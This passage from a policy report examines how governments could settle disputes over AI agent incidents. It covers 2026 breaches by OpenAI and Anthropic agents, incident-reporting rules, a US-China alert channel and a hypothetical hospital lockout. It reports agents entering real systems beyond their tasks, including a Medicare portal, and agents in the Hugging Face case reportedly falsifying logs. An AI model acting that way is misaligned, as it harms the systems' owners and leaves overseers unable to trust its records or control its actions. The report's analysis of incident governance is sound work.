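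Findings like these depend on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which OpenAI held. Hugging Face could see what had happened on its own servers, but not why. OpenAI, the company responsible for the agents, therefore controlled the most important evidence, much as Germany held the submarine's log in the Tubantia inquiry.

Because of METR and Redwood, Hugging Face did not have to rely solely on OpenAI's word. Their work was the closest to an impartial inquiry in any of these cases, but METR was studying how the agents behaved, not what OpenAI owed Hugging Face.

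The known consequences mostly concern OpenAI's own conduct. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September. Neither step compensates Hugging Face, though the two companies may have privately settled any claim for payment.

### Other breaches during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute each published accounts of agents acting without permission against real systems and people during tests, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs.

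Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest breach at least three months after it happened. In September Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. By then the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

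In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the developers had given their agents hacking tasks, but the agents reached real targets by mistake. The agent that got into an Australian government website had a more ordinary assignment.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public medical spending, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of a press report, adds that the agent visited three government websites. Much of the data it collected was public, but it also opened private files of general Medicare data. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that it had accessed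 any patient's records.

OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August. On 10 September, about 12 weeks after the breach, it emailed a general inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

Most of the 84-day delay came before OpenAI discovered the breach. Depending on which day in August that was, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover it and another 10 to 40 days to send the email. A law requiring notice within 15 days of discovery would therefore have shortened the delay by at most 25 days. Shortening it further would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents better or Services Australia to detect the intrusion itself.

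Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces a further nine-day delay inside the Australian government, using emails and text messages released on 23 November. OpenAI had made this delay more likely by emailing a general address, although it had better contacts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, about a week before the email arrived.

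After the breach became public, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese sharply criticised OpenAI and said an inquiry would consider whether the company could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). He also spoke to Altman, who conceded that OpenAI had "problems" with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report that relies on the BBC.

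OpenAI apologised in late September and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). The officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at the hearing in early October and described new internal measures for controlling agents (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Anthropic also appeared at the hearing, and both companies told the committee that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that such reporting was still voluntary.

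A public hearing is a good way for politicians to get an apology and a promise, but they can't do much there to check a technical account. The government also ordered a rapid review. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which include a deadline for reporting AI incidents and a new regulator that can test models and impose penalties. The government will also consider a new crime of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm. Albanese plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

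OpenAI will probably face no penalty. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. By November Albanese was calling the hack minor. The government seems to have accepted most of OpenAI's account of what the agent did, while still objecting to how long the company took to report it.

Conciliation would have added little here because the two sides mostly agreed on the facts, the damage was small, and Australia could respond by changing the law, which an injured company cannot do.

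One recommendation does resemble the without-prejudice rule in conciliation. Companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties.

### Who has to report an AI incident

Some governments already require developers to report AI incidents, but they disagree about what an incident is, mainly about whether to count events that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions below.

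| Source and term | What counts | Harm needed? | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, "incident" | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | No | Voluntary, to a public archive |
| OECD, "AI incident" | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Yes | No duty, but a proposed common standard |
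| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | To national authorities within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of the developer by a model | Not for deception | To the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

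(A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone who copies them has the model.)

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version would have covered only events on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to Mondaq, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU deadlines in the table apply to systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

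OpenAI probably would not have had to report either of its 2026 breaches under these definitions. The Medicare breach injured nobody and disrupted no essential service, so it probably falls outside both the Californian and European definitions. The falsified logs in the Hugging Face case come closer to meeting California's clause on deception, but that clause requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe and excludes deception during a test designed to produce it. The July test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion applies. The AI Incident Database could record both breaches.

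Legislators evidently wrote these thresholds with deaths and disasters in mind, which makes sense for an emergency office that cannot read a report about every error. But a dispute can start over much less damage, as one did in Australia.

The rules also treat each event separately. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and colleagues, who compared the Californian and European laws and found no general duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to be reportable. If one agent quietly entered twenty government portals in twenty countries, the rules might not require anyone to report any of the entries.

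Duties are weaker elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no leading AI developer. They found that only 22 per cent of the provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses and incident reporting were in binding law. Where governments require incident reports, companies often have to send them through channels built for other purposes.

Reporting under the Californian law also leaves a gap in disputes between countries, because the developer tells a Californian agency even if the damage is in Australia. Someone would still have to pass the warning on to the Australian government.

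### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China are trying to set up a channel for such warnings. Their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI took place in California in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Later that year the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They returned to the idea of an emergency channel in May 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

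On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the announcement did not limit the channel to such incidents.

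Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks for the United States. On 10 November he said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

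Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not explain what they would be (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

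The leaders' meeting was separate from the AI dialogue. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had held the dialogue's first session in September, and that the two governments had set the next for 27 November. Possible subjects include AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

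The U.S.-China alert channel still lacked its main working rules in November. In September, it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In his November remarks, Bessent gave no starting date and did not explain how either side would handle an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

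Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

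Triolo also pointed out that each government first needs rules that make its own companies report serious incidents. This limits the channel, because a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. OpenAI took at least 44 days to notice its agent's visit to the Medicare portal, and a hotline would not have shortened that delay.

A government may not believe even a prompt alert. If an American company's agent shut down a Chinese hospital, Washington could use the channel to say it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. An alert sent before the other side has noticed any damage is more convincing, since a deliberate attacker has little reason to announce itself. Suspicion already exists. In the interview where he described the agreement on military AI, Bessent also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

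To check an American explanation, China would need the company's records or an investigator it trusted. If the explanation proved correct, the two governments would still have to agree on compensation and on how to prevent another accident. The channel as announced carries warnings but includes no one empowered to establish facts or propose terms.

Adding those functions would be politically difficult. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States would therefore probably object to an investigation by a UN body. A small commission appointed by the two governments for one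 incident would be easier to reconcile with both positions.

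## Applying conciliation to an AI incident

Governments have no experience of taking an AI incident to conciliation, so the case below is hypothetical and its deadlines are suggestions.

A firm in state A runs an agent that looks for security faults in its customers' software. On day 0 the agent locks the records and scheduling system of a hospital group in state B. Twelve hospitals turn ambulances away for three days, and a patient dies on the way to a more distant hospital. B's security agency traces the intrusion to servers in A and suspects A's intelligence service. A's government says it knows nothing about the intrusion.

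Assume that A and B had already agreed on a procedure and a list of possible commissioners. Without that preparation they could lose months, as Britain and Denmark did over the Red Crusader.

### From the first alert to a settlement proposal

| Day | Step | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B alerts A and asks it to preserve all records | The agent may still be active elsewhere |
| 2 | A acknowledges the alert, and the firm stops the agent and seals its records | Routine deletion can soon destroy logs |
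| 3 | A standstill begins | B's leaders will soon face calls to retaliate |
| 6 | A gives its first explanation | The firm needs a few days to check its systems |
| 10 | Both governments sign the terms of reference, and five commissioners start work | The list and a draft text already exist |
| 30 | The commission issues a first factual note | The basic facts should be clear before the public loses patience |
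| 44 | The standstill ends unless both governments renew it | They get two weeks to absorb the note |
| 120 | The commission delivers its full report | Its experts need time to test the system and question staff |
| 150 | It makes a private settlement proposal | It first discusses the findings with each side separately |
| 180 | The governments answer, and any renewed standstill ends | Neither can use the procedure to delay indefinitely |

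B's first alert should describe the outage and the suspicious traffic without accusing anyone. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) leaves intent out of its criteria because responders can rarely establish it in the first hours. The paper cites the international health rules, under which states report a dangerous outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. The firm may learn of the incident from B. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents.

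During the standstill, B would not retaliate with sanctions or a cyberattack of its own, though it could repair its hospitals and block traffic from A. The firm would not restart the agent or alter its records. B should agree to renew the standstill on day 44 only if the commission confirms that it has received those records. This condition gives A a reason to make the firm cooperate.

Each government would name one commissioner. The other three would come from the agreed list: a chair with diplomatic experience, a specialist in AI agents and a specialist in hospital systems. An outside institution, such as the Permanent Court of Arbitration, would fill any seat still empty on day 10. The firm would not name a commissioner, but it should sign the parts of the terms of reference on evidence and payment so that it is bound by them. The oil companies in the Timor Sea conciliation were not bound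 in this way.

The first note would cover only what the agent did and whether it has stopped. Air accident investigators work similarly. International rules ask them for a preliminary report within 30 days, and the investigations aim to prevent another accident, not to assign blame.

A note like this can reduce suspicion without mentioning intent. Suppose B initially believes there is a 30 per cent chance that A attacked it. B then learns from the note that the agent also damaged two companies in A. B thinks this would happen in 10 per cent of deliberate attacks and 60 per cent of accidents, so it should now put the chance of an attack at about 7 per cent. B shouldn't go much lower, because a careful attacker might damage its own companies as a disguise.

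The full report would come 110 days after the commissioners start work, somewhat longer than the admirals took in 1905. If the commissioners find that the incident was an accident and that the safeguards were weak, they might propose that the firm pay the hospitals' costs and compensate the patient's family. A would require firms to limit such agents to a list of permitted targets, and B would withdraw its accusation. Neither A nor the firm would admit liability.

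### Five questions to keep apart

The terms of reference should list five separate questions, because each depends on different evidence and has different consequences.

| Question | Main evidence | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | The agent's logs, and records from the hospitals and network providers | Whether the danger is over |
| Who set it running? | Accounts, payments and instructions | Who should explain and pay |
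| Did anyone intend the result? | Instructions and messages between staff | Whether B was attacked |
| Were the safeguards adequate? | Test results, permissions and approvals | What the firm must change |
| What did A's government know? | Contracts, earlier warnings and official correspondence | Whether A itself is responsible |

The agent may have locked the records as a deliberate step in its task even though nobody at the firm wanted it to. Its written reasoning would then help explain what it did, but would not be evidence of what any person intended. Weak safeguards do not prove an attack either. The commission should judge the safeguards by a standard fixed in advance, such as the firm's own published policy and the practice of similar firms at the time, so that they do not look inadequate simply because they failed.

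The hardest question is probably what A's government knew. A state is not normally responsible for what a private firm does merely because the firm is on its territory, but it can be if its officials directed the act or knowingly allowed it. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn of mines that damaged two British destroyers, although nobody had proved who laid them. The court inferred that Albania must have known about the mines because it kept a close watch on the strait. The judges accepted indirect evidence because a state controls most of the proof on its own territory. The same inference would be weaker for an AI agent, since few governments watch their data centres as closely as Albania watched that strait.

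The commission also needs to set its standard of proof. According to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's summary of a talk by Yael Ronen, treaties contain very little on who must prove a state's role in a cyber operation, and to what standard.

### Obstacles to establishing the facts

An AI agent can do damage in seconds. Gomez and colleagues note that a malicious input can spread between agents long before governments can coordinate, which takes them hours or days. Governments could agree on an automatic step, like the circuit breakers that halt stock trading when prices move too fast. An alert from B would oblige the firm to suspend the agent within an hour, before anyone had shown that the agent was responsible. But false alarms would be harmful if the agent also did essential work in A, and a hostile government could send alerts just to disrupt a competitor.

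The accused firm also holds most of the records. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of the agent's actions, any changes to its task or permissions, and who approved its safeguards. On day 2 the firm could give a neutral institution an encrypted copy and a hash, a short code computed from the files that would no longer match if anyone altered them. This would protect the records from that day on, but it wouldn't show that they were complete or true when the firm handed them over, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly falsified logs. The commissioners would therefore have to compare the firm's records with those of the hospitals and network providers. The files may also contain private data about patients and customers, which is a reason to limit who can read them.

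Trade and military secrets require tiered access. All five commissioners could see a summary of the evidence, while only the technical members read the logs. A small team approved by both governments could examine the model on the firm's premises and report only the answers to agreed questions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host state may similarly limit what inspectors see by covering sensitive displays and logging off computers. Such limits work less well in an AI incident, because the computers hold the evidence. B would also have to trust answers that its own officials could not check, and A would probably refuse even this limited access if its armed forces used the same model.

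Findings may be impossible to reproduce once the firm has changed its model. The firm should be free to fix the copies it is using, but it should keep the original version with its settings, tools, instructions and stored memory so that the experts can run it repeatedly in a copy of the hospital system. An AI agent does not always act the same way twice. If it locks the records in only one run out of 200, there is a 61 per cent chance that the experts will not see the behaviour in 100 test runs. They would need about 600 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. They also cannot fully recreate the websites and other systems the agent interacted with on day 0, so a failure to reproduce the incident would not clear the firm.

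Finally, few people both understand these systems well and have no ties to the firms that build them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, and that far fewer are critical to the most advanced systems. The governments could keep a list of academics and public researchers from other countries, require them to disclose payments and shareholdings, and have a second team review their work. This would exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest. But academics also depend on AI firms for research grants and access to models, and someone who has never worked with a frontier system may miss what a former employee would notice.

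B may also be much less able than A to check the evidence. Digital Watch's *Cyber-accountability* reports that Serge Droz of the ICT4Peace Foundation described a large gap between states, technology companies and intelligence agencies in their forensic resources for investigating cyberattacks. The procedure could pay for B's experts, but money will not quickly give a small state the experience of A's intelligence agencies.

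### Deciding which incidents to escalate

The hypothetical procedure starts with an alert, so governments need to know which incidents deserve one. Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible criteria and kept eight. An assessor works through them in order, then escalates the incident internationally, alerts other countries, or takes no international action.

| Criterion | Answer in the hospital case |
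|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Unclear at first, but doubtful cases stay in the process |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Yes |
| 3. Did it give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal a dangerous model, or has the developer lost the ability to stop the system? | Only if the firm cannot stop the agent |
| 4. Does it belong to a pattern of incidents with a shared cause? | Unknown |
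| 5. Has it caused recognised harm at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Probably, because of the death |
| 6. Does its spread across borders require international coordination? | Yes while the agent is active, probably not once it has stopped |
| 7. Will irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? | Probably not |
| 8. Did a near miss expose a weakness that other systems may share? | Possibly |

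In this case the death would probably lead to escalation under the fifth criterion. Suppose instead that the firm had stopped the agent quickly, and the hospitals had only postponed operations. All the harm would be in B, it would no longer be spreading, and it might not reach level 4. The assessor would then send at most an alert, even if B were considering retaliation, because the sixth and seventh criteria concern where the harm spreads, not whether the person responsible is in another country. Governments that want to prevent disputes could add a ninth criterion, whether one government suspects another, since suspicion is much easier to establish on the first day than intent.

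Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten documented incidents. They escalated five:

- a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code
- the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with xAI's Grok
- psychological harm to users of chatbots in several countries
- a Russian military intelligence influence campaign
- a related effort to plant disinformation in the data that AI developers use for training

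Two of the five incidents led to alerts. In one, researchers found an exposed database of AI agents' accounts. In the other, an AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code. The remaining three required no international action: an alleged poison plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed, Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

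The exercise revealed weaknesses, but it did not measure accuracy, because nobody had independently decided the right outcomes. The severity scale did not work for the deepfakes or the psychological harm, since its upper levels describe more tangible damage. The paper also gives severity as the reason for escalating the deepfake case in one passage and cross-border spread in another. The military targeting case was excluded because it was military, although the second criterion excludes no field of use. That inconsistency would matter if the agent in the hospital case belonged to A's armed forces.

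In nearly every incident, the assessors lacked data that the developer or operator held. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the company sees the dangerous event but not always the harm, which is visible to people who didn't see the event. The hospital case has the same problem, so B and the firm have good reason to preserve their records at the same time.

### The dispute article in a draft superintelligence agreement

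Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a full draft of an agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit AI training and monitor the chips used for it.

Under Article XI, a state with a concern notifies the other state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The hypothetical procedure borrows roughly these deadlines. If the explanation is not enough, the complaining state can go to the Executive Council, which can ask the coalition's technical body to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend ways to resolve the matter. These steps resemble conciliation, but the council can also find that a state has broken the agreement, and then require extra monitoring, make the state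 give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "protective actions", which under Article XII include sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities.

Scher and colleagues took the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model. It gives a state up to ten days to answer a request for clarification, which they cut to five because AI develops quickly. They hoped that governments would wait for a ruling before taking protective action, but Article XI does not commit them to this, and a government that already believes it was attacked may not wait even five days. After the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Britain publicly gave Russia until the end of the following day to explain itself, and Russia objected that the convention allowed ten days.

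The council's membership is a more serious weakness. It would start with only the United States and China, and both would have to approve any challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote against it. No state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so a stronger rule does not guarantee that inspections will happen. The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both powers run their own verification and see all the technical body's data.

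The agreement would probably not cover the hospital case, because the agent could disable a hospital without the firm breaking any limit on training or research. Its deadlines and closed technical sessions are still worth copying. But the power to punish would make A far more defensive, since A could lose hardware or be exposed to attack if it admitted a mistake.

### Proposals for independent attribution of cyberattacks

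Investigators of cyberattacks have long faced B's first problem, finding out who was responsible. In 2016 Microsoft proposed an intergovernmental body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*. Microsoft then paid for a RAND Corporation study, *Stateless Attribution* by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, which proposed a consortium with no government members. The consortium would investigate at a victim's request, publish its findings and leave any punishment to others. The Internet Governance Project (2017) quotes Davis and colleagues as wanting members from across geopolitical lines, so that politics would be less likely to taint the findings.

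In *Trust and Attribution in Cyberspace*, Droz and Stauffacher (2018) proposed a looser network of organisations that would review each other's attributions. A speaker at the Internet Governance Forum (2019) cited chemical and biological weapons cases as an inspiration, because several independent laboratories analyse samples from the same incident. Such analysis has limits, as it did after the Salisbury poisoning, when international inspectors confirmed which nerve agent had been used but did not name the attacker.

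Both proposals leave out governments, which often hold the best evidence. The same speaker said that attribution may depend on human sources that only intelligence agencies have. Some states say they have no duty to disclose such evidence, according to Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky. A body without governments may be more independent, but the accused state can dismiss its findings as easily as North Korea dismissed the investigation of the Cheonan.

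An independent network would also be only partly helpful in the hospital case. The firm might admit the agent was its own, and the dispute would then be about intent and what officials knew, which analysis of network traffic seldom reveals. The network would be more useful as a source of technical commissioners and reviewers.

The Internet Governance Project (2019) warns that fact-finding resembles only the data collection stage of science. Investigators must also form hypotheses, test them and interpret the results. Before opening the firm's logs, the commissioners could write down what they expect to find after an accident and after an attack. This would make it harder to fit the evidence to an explanation they already preferred.

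### The case for binding inspection or liability

Every step in the hypothetical procedure depends on A's continued cooperation. A firm with something to hide may withhold its most damaging records, and A may protect it. Gomez and colleagues expect developers not to share such data with an incident registry unless the law requires it. Cyberattacks have raised a similar problem. All UN members accepted norms for state behaviour in cyberspace in 2021, but CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* argues that agreement on norms has not been enough by itself. Binding inspection would let outsiders collect evidence before anyone could remove it.

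Binding liability would address compensation. Under the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981. A similar rule for AI agents would get the hospitals paid without a finding on intent or safeguards, but B would still need an inquiry to learn whether it had been attacked.

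The states whose participation matters most may not accept binding rules. Even under the space convention, a claims commission's decision is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed to be bound. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that China regards American proposals to limit a technology as "a trap". In the same article, Aalok Mehta, an AI policy researcher, reported almost no support among American policymakers for formal AI governance talks with China. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former American official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

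Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, explains why governments would resist giving an expert council the power to decide. They may weigh the risks and benefits of AI differently from the council, and would see its power as a limit on their sovereignty. If an agreement can't be enforced, Finke expects states to comply mainly to avoid damaging their reputations. But he thinks governments accept more intrusive rules when they believe the danger is great enough, as they did with nuclear inspections. The political limits of 2026 may therefore not last, especially after a serious incident.

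Governments can combine binding and non-binding measures. A can pass a law, enforceable in its own courts, that requires its firms to keep logs and give them to an investigator, while the commission's findings and proposals remain non-binding between A and B. This combination seems more achievable than an international right of inspection, and it deals with the most urgent problem, the loss of evidence. However, A's government would decide whether to enforce the law against its own firm, and might be least willing to do so when its own officials were involved.

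### Which disputes suit conciliation

Conciliation works best when the incident was probably an accident and both governments want to close the matter. Money, repairs or new safeguards should be able to put most of the harm right, and the firm must be able to produce records. For a minor breach like the Australian one, a direct apology will be quicker. Two firms with a contract can use a court or arbitration, or a standing board if they set one up in advance.

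Conciliation does not suit a deliberate attack. The attacking government already knows the answer to the main question and has a strong incentive to use the standstill to destroy evidence or prepare another attack. The victim needs to defend itself and find allies, and a proposal halfway between the two positions would reward the attacker. A commission might still establish facts for other governments to use, but it would then be conducting an inquiry rather than conciliation.

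None of the five incidents that Gomez and colleagues escalated is an obvious candidate for conciliation either. Three were deliberate campaigns linked to states. The other two, involving deepfakes and psychological harm, affected people in many countries, whose regulators can act directly against the companies. An incident can therefore be serious enough for international action but unsuitable for conciliation. Conciliation can suit a smaller accident that has led two governments to suspect each other.

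Some cases fall in between. If criminals had hijacked the firm's agent, A and B could still use the procedure to establish how the criminals got in, settle who pays for the damage and agree on how to pursue them. In the hospital case, B cannot know at the start whether it is dealing with an accident. It can reasonably accept a six-week standstill to find out, provided it keeps the right to defend its networks and may leave as soon as the commission finds that an official of A gave the order.
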